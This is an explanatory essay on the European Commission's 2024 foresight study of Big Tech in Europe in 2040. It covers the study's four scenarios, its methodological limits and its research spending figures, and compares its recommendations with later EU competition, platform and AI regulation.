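# "Futures of Big Tech in Europe": the European Commission's 2024 scenarios for 2040 and their policy implications

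## Who made the study, and how

*Futures of Big Tech in Europe: Scenarios and Policy Implications* is a foresight study of the place that very large technology companies might hold in Europe in 2040. Public bodies use foresight to think through several possible futures systematically so that they can choose better policies today. The usual result is a set of scenarios, or descriptions of possible futures. They are not forecasts and have no probabilities attached. The Directorate-General for Research and Innovation (DG RTD), the European Commission department in charge of research policy, published the study, and the manuscript dates from January 2024.

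Four academics from outside the Commission wrote "Futures of Big Tech in Europe": Sandro Mendonça, who coordinated the work, Daniele Archibugi, Anna Gerbrandy and Lena Tsipouri. They worked for DG RTD through the Foresight on Demand consortium. ERA Portal Austria (2024), an information site on European research, describes the consortium as a group of people and organisations that links foresight practitioners to support EU research policy. The consortium also hosts the online platform futures4europe. The Big Tech study is one of eight "deep dives" the consortium produced. The European Office of Cyprus reproduced DG RTD's announcement of all eight. The other seven deal with intellectual property, scientific advice to governments, the use of land and sea, green jobs, social confrontation and democracy, civic resilience, and the mingling of criminal and lawful business.

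DG RTD wanted the eight studies to prompt ideas for the next Framework Programme, the EU research funding programme that will follow Horizon Europe (2021–2027). So the first readers were people who plan research budgets, but much of what the four authors recommended concerns competition law and platform regulation, which other Commission departments handle.

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, also does foresight, but it did not produce this study. Mendonça and his co-authors cite the JRC's *Reference foresight scenarios of the global standing of the European Union* (2023), which also describes four possible futures for 2040. In "Storms", societies turn inward and regional blocs harden. "Endgame" is a race for growth at the expense of well-being. In "Struggling synergies", the world cooperates on climate change but neglects most other environmental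 problems. In "Opposing views", one alliance bent on regenerating nature faces another that exploits it. The JRC team kept the scenarios broad so that officials in any policy field could adapt them. It spent two and a half years on them and involved more than 100 experts. The Big Tech study is much smaller, was done more quickly, and covers a narrower subject.

### The forerunner of 2022

DG RTD had already published one scenario about Big Tech, "Big tech shapes Europe". It is one of five scenarios in *After the new normal* (2022), a report on Europe after the Covid-19 pandemic. The same consortium produced that report with a different team, led by Kerstin Cuhls of the German research institute Fraunhofer ISI. The bibliography of the 2024 study does not list the report, although the older scenario directly addresses a question that also arose in the 2024 study, namely what happens if Europe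 succeeds in building Big Tech companies of its own.

The scenario begins with fear that American and Chinese multinationals will take over critical industries. To gain time, the EU tightens its rules. It taxes digital business more strictly, acts against monopolies and extends the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its law on how organisations may collect and use personal data. Protected by these rules, start-ups begin to run public services, first in health care, with the state as part-owner. Small AI and automation firms team up with Europe's established makers of vehicles and machinery. By 2030 they lead in several niche markets. By 2040 those niches have become trillion-euro markets, and the EU's technology sector matches those of the United States and China.

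The scenario also has drawbacks. The companies are so popular and indispensable that officials hesitate to do anything that might hurt them, and antitrust law barely constrains them. They keep their taxes low, shape public procurement and set the agenda for publicly funded research. University research has become, in the report's words, "a training apparatus for future private sector labour needs". Medicine has two tiers, more countries have left the Union, and Europe's consumption still exceeds what the planet can sustain. These Big Tech companies are European, but Europeans have no more control over them than they had over foreign ones.

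Cuhls and her colleagues also asked experts how likely and how important such developments were, by means of a Delphi survey, a method that collects and compares expert judgements on a list of statements. The answers on this scenario were uneven:

- On the statement that global corporations will have captured governments by 2040 and steer public research money to their own ends, 31% of respondents rated the likelihood high and a further 13% very high.
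- Few believed that multinationals would fund and manage 90% of European research. Most objected to the size of the figure and accepted the direction.
- The idea of a wholly private education system found even less support: 91% put its likelihood somewhere between very low and moderate.

These opinions are from 2021 and, according to the report, may reflect some optimism bias among the respondents. They still give a rough idea of which parts of the story informed people took seriously, and the 2024 scenarios include nothing similar.

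### From factors of change to policy advice

Mendonça and his co-authors started from a list of factors of change, meaning developments that could alter the position of very large technology firms in Europe by 2040. From these they derived two axes. One runs from open to restricted international exchange, and the other from an economy that favours very large research-based firms to one in which smaller firms can compete. Pairing the ends of the two axes gave four combinations, and they developed each into a scenario.

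The authors wrote a short sketch of each of the four worlds and sent the sketches to experts. The "scenario sprint" workshops followed. The European Commission's 2022 report also uses this term, for a compressed procedure that combines exploratory workshops, an analysis of how factors affect one another, and a good deal of creative writing. Foresight specialists then tested the scenarios. The last step was a policy workshop on what the EU and its member states should do. The core of the work took place in September and October 2023.

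Scenario writers often use two crossed axes because they make the scenarios distinct and easy to remember, but the choice of axes settles a great deal in advance. Cuhls's team had worked from a wider set of factors, combined their possible outcomes, and placed the finished scenarios on a grid of economic strength and EU cohesion. Neither of the 2024 axes measures EU cohesion, so readers who think the main uncertainty about Big Tech in Europe is whether 27 governments can agree will have to look for it within the individual scenarios.

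One of the two limits that "Futures of Big Tech in Europe" acknowledges is that a third of the stakeholders contacted took part. That is a reasonable rate for busy people on short notice, but on such a contested subject, those who took part may well have thought differently from those who didn't. This matters less for the scenarios than it would for a survey, because they don't estimate percentages. It matters more for the policy workshop, where participants' views fed directly into the advice.

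The other limit is that the study describes each scenario's end state in 2040 but does not analyse how Europe would get there. The 2022 report did describe its path, including tighter rules in the early 2020s and market leadership in niches by 2030, so readers can compare those steps with actual events. The 2024 scenarios have no agreed list of intermediate events to watch for, so any claim that Europe is now heading for one of them is the reader's own judgement. The omission also weakens the link between the scenarios and the policy advice, because a policy is normally one of the steps towards an outcome.

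### What counts as Big Tech

Mendonça and his co-authors use "Big Tech" to mean the largest corporations built on research-intensive technology of any kind. This includes pharmaceutical, mobility and aerospace firms, whereas newspapers usually use the term for a handful of American platform companies such as Google and Amazon. The broader definition is defensible because the study was written for a research department, which has good reason to care about every company whose laboratories rival public ones. It is also no longer easy to separate car makers from software companies.

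It does create a mismatch with the law, though, because the main EU rules on large technology firms apply to platforms. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets conduct rules for the largest platforms, known as gatekeepers. The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets out what platforms must do about illegal content and the wider risks their services create for society. Neither law is aimed at vaccine makers or aircraft builders, however large. The AI Act, which regulates AI systems and general-purpose AI models according to risk, applies across industries, but it was not yet in force when the authors finished their manuscript.

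The broad definition also affects how far behind Europe looks. As evidence of the gap, the study reports that only 11 of the world's 100 largest technology firms are European, and that the highest-placed is 13th. Europe's share is about twice as high among the 50 companies that spent most on research and development in 2023, whatever their industry: 22 were American and 11 came from the EU (Joint Research Centre, 2024). The two rankings use different measures, so the comparison is loose, but Europe does better on the second because it includes companies like Volkswagen, which spent €21.8bn. Volkswagen ranked fifth in the world and was the only EU company in the top ten. Europe therefore has Big Tech as the study defines it, but lacks the kind of company that newspapers mean by the term.

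### Research spending compared

According to the study, five American digital companies, including Amazon, spent €209.1bn on research and development in 2022. That is 2.19 times the entire seven-year budget of Horizon Europe, the EU's flagship research programme, which is €95.5bn.

The five company figures in the study's table add up to €189.1bn, which makes the ratio 1.98. The study's total is off by exactly €20bn, which looks like an addition error, but "about twice" is accurate with either total.

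It is harder to say whether Horizon Europe is the right comparison, and that choice affects the result far more than the slip does. The comparison sets seven years of the programme against one year of company spending. Horizon Europe is worth about €13.6bn a year, and the five companies spend some fourteen or fifteen times that. But Horizon Europe is only a small part of public research money in Europe, most of which comes from national budgets. EU governments together provide €117.4bn a year. The five companies spend more than that, but well under twice as much.

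| Public money compared | Amount | Ratio with the text's €209.1bn | Ratio with the table's €189.1bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Europe, all seven years | €95.5bn | 2.19 | 1.98 |
| Horizon Europe, one year | about €13.6bn | 15.3 | 13.9 |
| EU governments, one year | €117.4bn | 1.78 | 1.61 |

The last row seems the fairest comparison, since it sets one year against one year and counts most of the public spending. Even there, five companies outspend 27 governments. But companies mostly pay to develop their own products, while public grants pay for a good deal of work that anyone may use and that no firm would finance. This difference matters because "Futures of Big Tech in Europe" later advises using company budgets as a benchmark for public ones.

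Amazon does not report research and development spending separately but includes it in a broader line called "Technology and Content", as Buntz (2025) explained in *How much does Amazon invest in R&D?* for the trade magazine *R&D World*. The EU Industrial R&D Investment Scoreboard, the Commission's annual ranking of companies by research spending, relies on audited accounts, so it consistently left Amazon out, even though Amazon is arguably the largest spender of all. Mendonça and his co-authors probably took their Amazon figure from the broader line. If so, their total includes some costs that other companies would not call research, and the true ratio to Horizon Europe is somewhat below 1.98.

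It is hard to tell how much lower the true ratio of the five firms' research spending to Horizon Europe's budget is, but the error is limited. Every €10bn of other costs in the Amazon figure lowers the ratio by about 0.1. The five firms' spending would fall below the whole of Horizon Europe only if €93.6bn of the €189.1bn were something other than research, which is implausible for one company's accounting line. The headline is therefore imprecise but right in substance.

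The Scoreboard has since changed its treatment of Amazon. ERA Portal Austria's *EU companies increase R&D investment* (2026) dates the 2025 edition to 22 December 2025. That edition covers spending in 2024 and ranks Amazon first, with €65.3bn, according to Topyıldız's *2025 AB Endüstriyel AR-GE Yatırım Puan Tablosu*, a briefing note from the Turkish foundation İKV. Because of how Amazon has kept its accounts, that amount is probably an estimate and slightly less reliable than the figures near it in the table. Volkswagen has fallen from fifth to eighth place, losing one of those three places because Amazon now ranks above it.

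The wider trend that worried the four authors has continued. The world's 2,000 largest corporate investors spent €1,446.2bn on research and development in 2024, up 6.3% from 2023, according to the European Commission. Software accounted for a quarter of the total and cars for less than a seventh. The five biggest spenders were Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple, and the Commission says spending is becoming more concentrated, largely because of them.

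Companies based in the EU raised their research spending by 2.9% to €234bn, about 16% of the world total. The news service Science|Business compared that rise with 7.8% in the United States, 7.1% in Japan and 5.2% in China, and noted that it was Europe's slowest growth since 2014, excluding the pandemic year of 2020. Some areas did better, chiefly energy, where the EU's leading electricity and renewables companies increased their research spending by 19.8%. But car makers remain Europe's biggest spenders, while growth among the top spenders comes from software firms. Some economists call this pattern the "middle technology trap".

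## The four scenarios for 2040

Mendonça and his co-authors coined names for the ends of their two axes. "Openeering" is open international exchange, in which companies sell, invest and hire across most borders. "Closuring" is exchange managed within groups of countries, without every country shutting itself off. The members of such a group, called a "coopetitive club" in the study, cooperate and compete with one another while restricting exchange with other groups.

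The other axis runs from "hyperscaling", where the economy favours very large research-based firms, to "smallerscaling", where smaller and more specialised firms can compete. SwissCore, the Brussels office for Swiss research, describes this axis in *Implications of Big Tech's future in Europe* in terms of economies of scale, scope and networks. Economies of scale let a company spread the cost of developing a product over more customers. Economies of scope let it use data or know-how from one product to improve another. Network effects make a service more useful as more people join it. In a smallerscaling world, these advantages have faded or small firms have found ways round them.

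| | Openeering | Closuring |
|---|---|---|
| **Hyperscaling** | Winners tech all: a few American giants serve the world | Pax technologica: each bloc has giants of its own |
| **Smallerscaling** | Closet liberalism: small firms trade in open markets | Re-matching: new, publicly backed firms displace the old giants |

The authors also graded how close each world is to the end of an axis. "Winners tech all" combines moderate openness with intense hyperscaling, so even the scenario that suits the global giants best has some barriers between countries. The two closed worlds also seem to differ in degree. The AIT Austrian Institute of Technology, a research organisation whose staff used the scenarios in their own workshops, describes fully formed blocs in its summary of "Pax technologica", but says that in "Re-matching" globalisation has only passed its peak.

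### Winners tech all

Three American conglomerates run the infrastructure of daily life, and AI assistants are everywhere. Today's platforms have grown so much that, in SwissCore's summary, they replace traditional markets. A shop that can reach customers only through one company's marketplace depends as much on that company's rules and fees as on what its competitors do. According to AIT Austrian Institute of Technology's *How "Big Tech" is changing Austria*, the United States is the only superpower in this scenario and sets the main political and economic agendas.

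In this scenario, Europe is mostly a customer. Europeans get the services, which are probably good, but they worry about privacy and concentrated power, and the important decisions are made in American headquarters.

People in this scenario expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match humans at nearly any intellectual task, in 2050, so the three conglomerates have gained their power by 2040 without it. Their power comes from owning the systems everyone else has to use, and AI makes those systems more convenient and harder to leave. If general AI came much sooner, the scenario itself would have to change. Its owners might become even more powerful, but governments would also have a far more urgent reason to take control of it.

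### Pax technologica

In this scenario, the world has split into rival blocs, and politics determines how they trade. Each government protects its home market and promotes its own large firms, which limits what foreign giants can do there. Large firms still have an advantage, so today's platforms survive, but they have lost much of their reach outside their own bloc.

In "Pax technologica", Europe both regulates and supports European champions. SwissCore presents this as a balance between innovation and consumer protection, which is a generous reading. A government that has spent years building up a company has a reason to enforce the rules leniently, as officials did in the 2022 forerunner scenario. "Pax technologica" is more stable only if the people who enforce the rules can keep some distance from those who promote the champions.

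The blocs also pay to duplicate a good deal of work. If companies can't easily sell AI systems from one bloc to another, each bloc needs its own, along with the computing capacity and specialists to build them. The AIT researchers add that less globalisation would slow the international flow of knowledge and so harm the quality of research. They were writing about Austria, which depends heavily on foreign trade, and concluded that it would do better if globalisation continued, despite the appeal of hosting some of Europe's new giants. Other small exporting countries in the EU might well reach the same conclusion, which would make it hard for the EU to agree on how closed to be.

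### Re-matching

Many of today's giants have lost their position to new companies, partly through the efforts of coalitions of governments, businesses and civil society. In SwissCore's summary, productive investment is in a long boom and Europe has workable alternatives to Big Tech. Publicly backed companies lead new fields of technology. They are modelled on Airbus, the aircraft maker that several European governments supported together so that Europe could compete with American manufacturers.

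Daniele Archibugi, one of the study's four authors, has since argued for a policy very close to this. In *Building the competences for a European Renaissance* (2026), he calls for a long-term commitment to creating a few transnational companies, with close ties to government, in today's dominant industries. He attributes part of Airbus's success to how it anchored itself in particular regions, where it created innovation networks and contributed to local development.

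Airbus is an encouraging example, but it began in 1970 and did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003. The "Re-matching" scenario allows about half that time. An aircraft model also sells for decades, which gives a latecomer time to learn, whereas a software company can lose its lead in a few years. A market that changes quickly is hard for a public consortium to follow, but it gives newcomers more chances to enter.

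"Re-matching" is also oddly placed on the grid. It belongs at the smaller-scaling end, yet Airbus is an enormous company and counts as Big Tech under the study's broad definition. Archibugi himself calls the companies he has in mind "Big Tech". The scenario makes more sense as a change in which firms are large and who backs them. Today's platforms shrink, several newer companies grow in separate fields, and none of them controls as much of daily life as the three conglomerates of "Winners tech all". Read this way, though, "Re-matching" is closer to "Pax technologica" than it appears in the table, because both contain big European companies backed by governments.

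### Closet liberalism

The old tech giants still exist in this scenario, but they have become dull utilities, much like electricity companies, and few ambitious graduates want to work for them. Small firms and regional clusters thrive in open international markets. According to the AIT researchers, digital technology increasingly allows people to deal with one another without a central intermediary, which makes a much more decentralised economy possible.

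States are weak in this scenario, which is a large difference from "Re-matching", where small and new firms also do well but governments actively help them. Entrepreneurs have room to experiment, but nobody organises large-scale efforts on their behalf.

SwissCore describes the outcome as a competitive European technology sector. That may be right, since a region can have many profitable technology firms without leading in the most expensive technologies. But Europe does not lead in AI or in quantum computing, which uses quantum physics to do calculations that are impractical on ordinary machines. Who does lead is less clear. If the best AI systems still cost enormous sums to build, it is hard to see how a world of small firms and weak states could produce them. Either the cost has fallen a great deal by 2040, or some governments outside Europe are still strong enough to pay.

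### One start-up in four worlds

The following example is based on the four scenarios and makes them easier to compare, but it does not appear in the study. Suppose a few researchers at a European university start a company whose AI system helps hospitals plan operations. They need computing power, patient data and hospitals willing to buy the system.

In "Winners tech all", the start-up rents its computing power from one of the three conglomerates and reaches hospitals through that conglomerate's assistants. Once the product works, the conglomerate can copy it or buy the start-up, and the founders sell. Hospitals worldwide may have the system within a year, which is good for patients, but most of the profit and the next round of research go to the United States. A competition authority could forbid the sale, but the start-up would still depend on the conglomerate for computing power and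 access to hospitals.

In "Pax technologica", European governments block a foreign takeover of the start-up and encourage hospitals to buy from European suppliers. The founders have less to fear from American competitors, but also much less chance of selling to American hospitals. These measures don't protect them from the European champion in health software, which also wants their product and may well absorb the start-up.

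In "Re-matching", several governments make the company part of a joint European programme for medical AI. Public hospitals in several countries become its first customers, and public investors take a stake. The company can then fund work that private investors would have considered too slow or risky. In return, ministers want a say in where it opens its offices. If officials choose a competing design, the company may suddenly lose its best customers.

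In "Closet liberalism", the founders keep their company independent. It is a good medium-sized business that sells to clinics on several continents. Computing power is a cheap commodity, and a cluster of similar firms nearby supplies staff and ideas. The company does not build the most advanced AI models, and it has trouble getting patient data from many countries at once because no government is strong enough to organise a common system.

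"Closet liberalism" may be the most comfortable of the four scenarios for the founders. A minister who wants a very large European AI company would prefer "Pax technologica" or "Re-matching", because only in those two does this start-up have an obvious route to becoming part of one. Both routes depend on governments that choose well and keep paying.

### Signals and switchers

The study lists "signals" and "switchers" to help readers tell which future is approaching. Signals are early signs that events are moving towards one of the scenarios, and switchers are developments that could turn events from one course to another.

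Similar ideas appear in the coordinator's earlier work. *Wild cards, weak signals and organizational improvisation* (Mendonça, Cunha and colleagues, 2003) proposed a way for organisations to manage damaging surprises. It defined "wild cards" as sudden and unique incidents that can be turning points for a trend or system. An organisation can anticipate some of these by scanning its surroundings for weak signals, but it has to improvise when the others occur, so the proposed approach combines both abilities. The scenarios for 2040 have the same limit, since a ministry that watches every item on a list can still miss the event that matters.

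A signal is useful only if it is more likely in one scenario than in the others. Heavy public investment by the EU in a European AI company, for example, would rule out very little, because governments support large European firms in both "Pax technologica" and "Re-matching". The fate of today's platforms would distinguish those two scenarios. The evidence would favour "Pax technologica" if the platforms kept their dominance at home while losing access to other blocs, and "Re-matching" if new companies were taking their customers everywhere. Falling profits at the giants would point to the lower half of the table, but only the state of international trade would show which side of it.

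Switchers are harder to use than signals because they change which scenario is unfolding as well as revealing it. A severe trade conflict could turn "Winners tech all" into "Pax technologica" within a few years, even if every earlier signal had pointed to a single world market. A technical change that made powerful AI cheap to build could shift either scenario towards smaller firms. Signals and switchers help an observer know what to look for, but not in what order, so they do not make up for the missing account of how Europe gets from the present to 2040.

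### Are the axes independent?

Two crossed axes work best when they are largely independent. The AIT researchers doubt that these are. They argue that Big Tech needs open global markets to expand, so a less global world would also support fewer global giants.

If the two axes are linked, some scenarios could be more likely than others. Suppose, for illustration, that an open world and a closed one are equally likely. If hyperscaling has an even chance in both, each scenario has a probability of 25%. If it has a 70% chance in an open world and a 30% chance in a closed one, "Winners tech all" and "Re-matching" rise to 35% each, while "Pax technologica" and "Closet liberalism" fall to 15% each. The study gives no probabilities, so such a link wouldn't contradict it. But in the linked case, a policymaker who gave all four scenarios equal weight would prepare too much for the two less likely ones.

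Foresight practitioners don't usually require the two axes to be strictly independent. *Scenarios* (2024), a worksheet from the British government's Futures Toolkit, tells organisers to sort the uncertainties into two categories, such as technological and social, and have participants vote on the most important in each. The Big Tech axes roughly fit that advice, since one is about politics between countries and the other is about technology and the size of firms. The worksheet's example crosses a short or long pandemic with international collaboration or isolation, and those two are surely also connected, since countries that work together are more likely to develop vaccines quickly. *Embedding Foresight in CPD*, a guide from the United Nations Development Programme, sets a more modest test, which is that each of the four combinations should be a distinct and plausible future.

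"Pax technologica" is quite plausible, because the AIT argument is about *global* giants and the study's axis is about very large firms in general. A closed world could have fewer companies that operate everywhere and still have a dominant company in every bloc. In China, for example, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, which SwissCore counts as Big Tech, all grew in a home market that is largely closed to some of their main American competitors.

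Closing markets does make it more expensive to be large, because development costs are spread over fewer users. If a product costs €10bn to develop and has four billion users, the development cost is €2.50 per user. With only the EU's roughly 450 million people as users, it is about €22. Some giants could not survive that. But the limited market would also protect those that did, because a small European competitor would have to recover its own development costs from the same users. So closure may well reduce the number of giants in the world while making the remaining ones harder to challenge inside each bloc. The AIT researchers are right that the axes are related, but the relation doesn't clearly favour smaller firms.

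Dominance by a few foreign companies also strengthens the case for shutting them out, and the forerunner scenario of 2022 began with the fear of such dominance. "Winners tech all" is therefore less secure than it looks, because its three conglomerates depend on other countries keeping their markets open, and each further success gives those countries a reason to close them.

Another problem is that the strength of governments has no axis of its own but changes with openness. In both closed worlds, European governments are active and fairly capable. In "Closet liberalism" they are weak, and in "Winners tech all" Washington and the three conglomerates make the important decisions. None of the four scenarios combines markets open to foreign companies with European governments strong enough to restrain large ones. Many people in Brussels would probably say they are trying to build such a Europe.

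## What the study advised on competition, platform rules, AI and research

Mendonça and his co-authors made general recommendations, which they meant to hold in every scenario, and offered a menu of policies for each scenario. They call a scenario a "strategic habitat" when they use it to look for policies that suit it. A government has to judge which scenario is coming before it can use one of the menus, but it can follow the general recommendations without making that judgement, provided they do hold in every scenario.

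The advice is based on the principles of pluralism, a cosmopolitan outlook and natural commons. Pluralism is roughly the wish to keep many independent firms, institutions and ideas. A cosmopolitan outlook favours exchange and cooperation with the rest of the world. Natural commons are resources that everyone depends on, such as water and a stable climate, and Big Tech's heavy use of resources is one reason to ask whether its influence is good for society. The recommendations don't always fit these principles. Pluralism is an awkward basis for building a few very large companies, and a cosmopolitan would want a good reason to favour a company because it is European.

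The EU has acted on most of these subjects since January 2024, but this does not show that the study influenced it. Some of the measures have well-documented origins elsewhere. For example, the law firm Cleary Gottlieb explained in *New Draft EC Merger Guidelines* (2026) that the new merger rules respond partly to the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank.

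### Competition

"Futures of Big Tech in Europe" called for consistent enforcement of competition law. It also raised the possibility of giving the Commission power to break up very large firms. It proposed limits on Big Tech's purchases of start-ups in two scenarios, "Pax technologica" and "Re-matching".

Consistency matters a good deal here because the study also calls for Europe to build large companies of its own, which officials may be reluctant to restrain. In September 2026 the Commission adopted guidelines on Article 102, the treaty article that bans companies from abusing a dominant position. The practices they cover include predatory pricing (selling at a loss to drive out a rival) and refusal to supply, as The Brussels Times reported in *New EU guidelines reshape battlefield for monopolies and fair competition* (2026). The Commission based the guidelines on court judgments and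 its own past cases, so they should make its decisions easier to predict, though not necessarily faster. It opened its case on Google's advertising technology in June 2021 and fined the company €2.95bn only in September 2025.

That case is also relevant to the break-up proposal, because the Commission said it might require Google to sell part of its advertising business. The general competition rules of 2003 already allow the Commission to order a company to change its structure if no milder remedy would end a violation equally well. Under the DMA, it can also order a break-up of a gatekeeper, or temporarily ban it from buying other companies, if it finds the gatekeeper in breach at least three times in eight years and the gatekeeper has kept or strengthened its position.

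A power to break up a company that has not broken the law would be new for the EU. Britain has had one for years, and Germany adopted a version in 2023. The Commission considered something similar in 2020, under the name "New Competition Tool", but did not propose it as a separate law. The argument for it is that a market can stop working without anyone misbehaving, for instance when network effects leave customers with no alternative. The main argument against it is that companies would invest less if they could lose part of their business just for succeeding. A break-up is also hard to reverse, which is a serious drawback in markets that change as quickly as AI.

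#### Purchases of start-ups

The advice on start-ups raises a problem of jurisdiction, because the Commission normally reviews a merger only if the companies' sales exceed certain thresholds. Under the main test, at least two of the companies must each sell more than €250m a year in the EU. If a large technology company paid €2bn for a laboratory with a promising AI model and €3m in sales, the deal would not meet that test, however important the model might have become.

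The Commission tried to get round this by encouraging national authorities to refer such deals to it, even when they had no power to review the deals themselves. It used such a referral to block the American company Illumina's purchase of Grail, a developer of cancer tests with no sales in Europe. In September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had exceeded its powers. The Commission can still accept referrals from countries whose own laws let them examine small deals. Italy used such a law to refer the chip designer Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli software start-up, and the Commission approved the deal in December 2024.

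On 7 December 2026 the Commission adopted new Merger Guidelines, which apply to deals notified from 1 January 2027. They include its first guidance on "killer acquisitions", in which a buyer may want to shut down a rival's unfinished product (*New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats*, The Brussels Times, 2026). This is the closest the EU has come to the study's proposal, but the guidelines only explain how the Commission will judge the deals that reach it and cannot lower the thresholds set in the merger regulation.

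The guidelines also contain an "Innovation Shield" for deals over research projects and innovative start-ups that the Commission considers harmless. There is good reason to have both. Many investors back a start-up because a larger company may buy it one day, so a general ban on such purchases would make it harder for founders to raise money. But a takeover can end the only serious challenge to a dominant firm. The limits that Mendonça and his co-authors proposed are easiest to defend in "Re-matching", where new companies have to stay independent long enough to displace the old ones. In "Pax technologica", the limits would have to cover European champions as well as foreign buyers.

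#### Room for European champions

The old merger guidelines dated from 2004 and 2008, and the European Commission described their revision as its broadest review of merger policy in two decades. The April 2026 draft was more favourable to scale. According to the law firm Reed Smith, it expressly endorsed mergers that bring useful scale while preserving effective competition in the EU, and it discussed cases in which "European champions" might form. Cleary Gottlieb, another law firm, noted that the draft also tightened the rules for acquisitions by dominant companies. These changes come close to the study's aim of giving European firms more room to grow and the established giants less room to expand through acquisitions. But the rules apply to companies of every nationality, so a European champion that becomes dominant will also face the stricter rules on acquisitions.

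The friendlier attitude to scale may change little. In the past ten years, the Commission approved more than 99% of the mergers it reviewed, and 95% without conditions. Merger control has therefore not directly stopped many European companies from growing, although in 2019 it did stop a famous attempt to create a champion by combining the train makers Siemens and Alstom. The percentages also leave out deals that companies never tried because they expected a refusal. National governments may be a larger obstacle, since a champion formed from companies in several countries needs several governments to accept it. EU law lets governments intervene in a merger to protect certain public interests even when it does no harm to competition, and the new guidelines advise on when they may do so.

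### Platform rules

On platforms, the study's advice is to "step-up enforcement of the digital package". It doesn't define "digital package", which presumably covers the DMA and the DSA. This is a weakness because enforcement works differently under each law. The Commission alone enforces the DMA, with help from national authorities. It shares enforcement of the DSA with national regulators and takes the lead on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

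In April 2025, the Commission closed two DMA cases with fines. It fined Apple €500m for preventing app developers from freely telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, and Meta €200m over the choice it gave users between accepting personalised advertising and paying a subscription. The annual report presented in *Commission publishes 2025 report on the Digital Markets Act implementation* (2026) includes both decisions. The DMA allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide annual sales, and each of these came to roughly 0.15%. A company might well treat a fine of that size as a business expense, but orders to change its conduct can cost it much more, so the size of the fines is a poor measure of how strict the enforcement was.

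The Commission published its first review of the law a year later. In *Review highlights Digital Markets Act remains fit for purpose* (2026), it credited the DMA with opening opportunities for businesses and developers and giving users more control over their devices. The department that enforces the law helped write this assessment, so it is not independent. Members of the European Parliament were less satisfied and pressed for much stronger enforcement, according to Table.Media's *DMA review* (2026).

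Many of the people and companies the Commission consulted wanted it to extend the DMA's obligations to AI and cloud computing, but it chose to focus on enforcing the existing ones, as Kirkwood reported in *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* (2026). The study's priorities are in almost the same order. That order makes sense if the main problem is that companies ignore the rules, but less sense if their power is moving into services the rules barely cover, such as the AI assistants in the "Winners tech all" scenario. The Commission may not need a new law for cloud computing, which the DMA already lists among the services it can cover. In November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether Amazon and Microsoft should count as gatekeepers for their cloud services.

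The Commission imposed the first fine under the DSA in December 2025, ordering X, formerly Twitter, to pay €120m. It found that X had sold the blue tick that users had taken as proof of identity, left gaps in its public record of advertisements, and obstructed researchers who wanted data. None of these charges required the Commission to decide which opinions people may publish, which probably made the case easier to defend. The DSA's harder duties concern the risks that a platform's design creates for society, and evidence of those risks takes longer to collect.

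#### One regulator or several

The four authors also advised against creating a separate national regulator for each new digital law. Small countries in particular have few people who understand both the technology and the law, and each new agency competes for them. Companies may also receive conflicting orders from different agencies about the same product. But a regulator with many duties can neglect the less popular ones, and a company that gains influence over it gains influence over all the areas it regulates.

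EU law leaves much of this choice to governments. The DSA requires each country to name a coordinator, which can be an existing body. Germany gave the job to the Bundesnetzagentur, which already regulated telecommunications and energy networks. Spain gave the DSA role to its competition authority but set up a new agency for AI.

In May 2025 the Commission took Czechia, Spain, Cyprus, Poland and Portugal to the Court of Justice because they had not named a DSA coordinator or had not given it the necessary powers. At the European level, the DSA partly addresses the shortage of money by charging the largest platforms a fee for their supervision. The DMA has no such fee. Adding one would be a fairly direct way to follow the study's advice, because more enforcement mostly means hiring more investigators.

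### AI and data protection

In "Winners tech all", the AI Act and the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, have both fallen short because supervisors lack the capacity to enforce them. This was already a familiar complaint about the GDPR in 2024. Cross-border cases under that law are led by the authority in the country where the company has its main European office. For many American technology firms that country is Ireland, so the regulator of a country of about five million people handles many of Europe's largest cases. In late 2025 the EU adopted a regulation that sets deadlines for cross-border investigations and will apply from April 2027. The deadlines may help with cases that authorities have neglected, but they do not give those authorities more staff.

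The AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its authors planned to phase it in:

- Bans on a few practices, such as some forms of social scoring, applied from February 2025.
- Duties for developers of general-purpose AI models followed in August 2025.
- Most rules for "high-risk" systems, including those that help to choose job applicants, were to apply from August 2026.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems. They would apply by December 2027 at the latest for most such systems, and by August 2028 for those built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The Commission argued that technical standards were late and that some countries had been slow to appoint their authorities. The scenario describes a very similar problem, but this one appeared before the main rules had begun to apply. A delay can be worthwhile if governments use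 it to hire and train people, but otherwise the same weak supervisors will face more capable AI systems when the rules take effect.

In the same proposal, the Commission wanted its own AI Office to take on more of the supervision, including of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. This would fit the advice against multiplying national regulators, but a mistake or political pressure at that one office would affect the whole EU.

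#### Agreement beyond Europe

The study calls for global alignment on AI safety, cybersecurity and warfare. The EU can set conditions for AI systems that companies sell in Europe, wherever the developers are based. It has far less influence over a model that a foreign company uses only in its own laboratories, or over another country's army. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, so following the advice on warfare would require other instruments.

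Governments made some progress in September 2024, when the EU, the United States and Britain signed a Council of Europe convention on AI, human rights and democracy, although it too leaves out national defence. But five months later the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration of an international AI summit in Paris, even though it was not binding and other governments with similar political systems supported it.

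Agreement would be easiest to reach in the two open scenarios but is probably most necessary in "Pax technologica", where rival blocs have reason to fear each other's AI systems. It may still be possible there, since the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear weapons by treaty while they were enemies. But they could use satellites to count each other's missiles, and a trained AI model is much easier to copy and hide. In a closed world, "alignment" would therefore have to include research on how one bloc could check another's promises.

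### Research and public money

The study's best-known recommendation is that Europe should develop its own leading technology companies as well as regulate foreign ones. According to SwissCore's summary, it also recommends comparing EU and national budgets for this and for research in general with past budgets and with what the technology giants do.

In July 2025 the Commission proposed €175bn for the next Framework Programme, which would run from 2028 to 2034. That is 83% more than Horizon Europe's €95.5bn, although inflation would absorb part of the increase. But it comes to €25bn a year, only about an eighth of what the five American companies in the study spent in 2022. The amount could still change, because member states must agree unanimously on the EU's long-term budget and the Parliament must consent.

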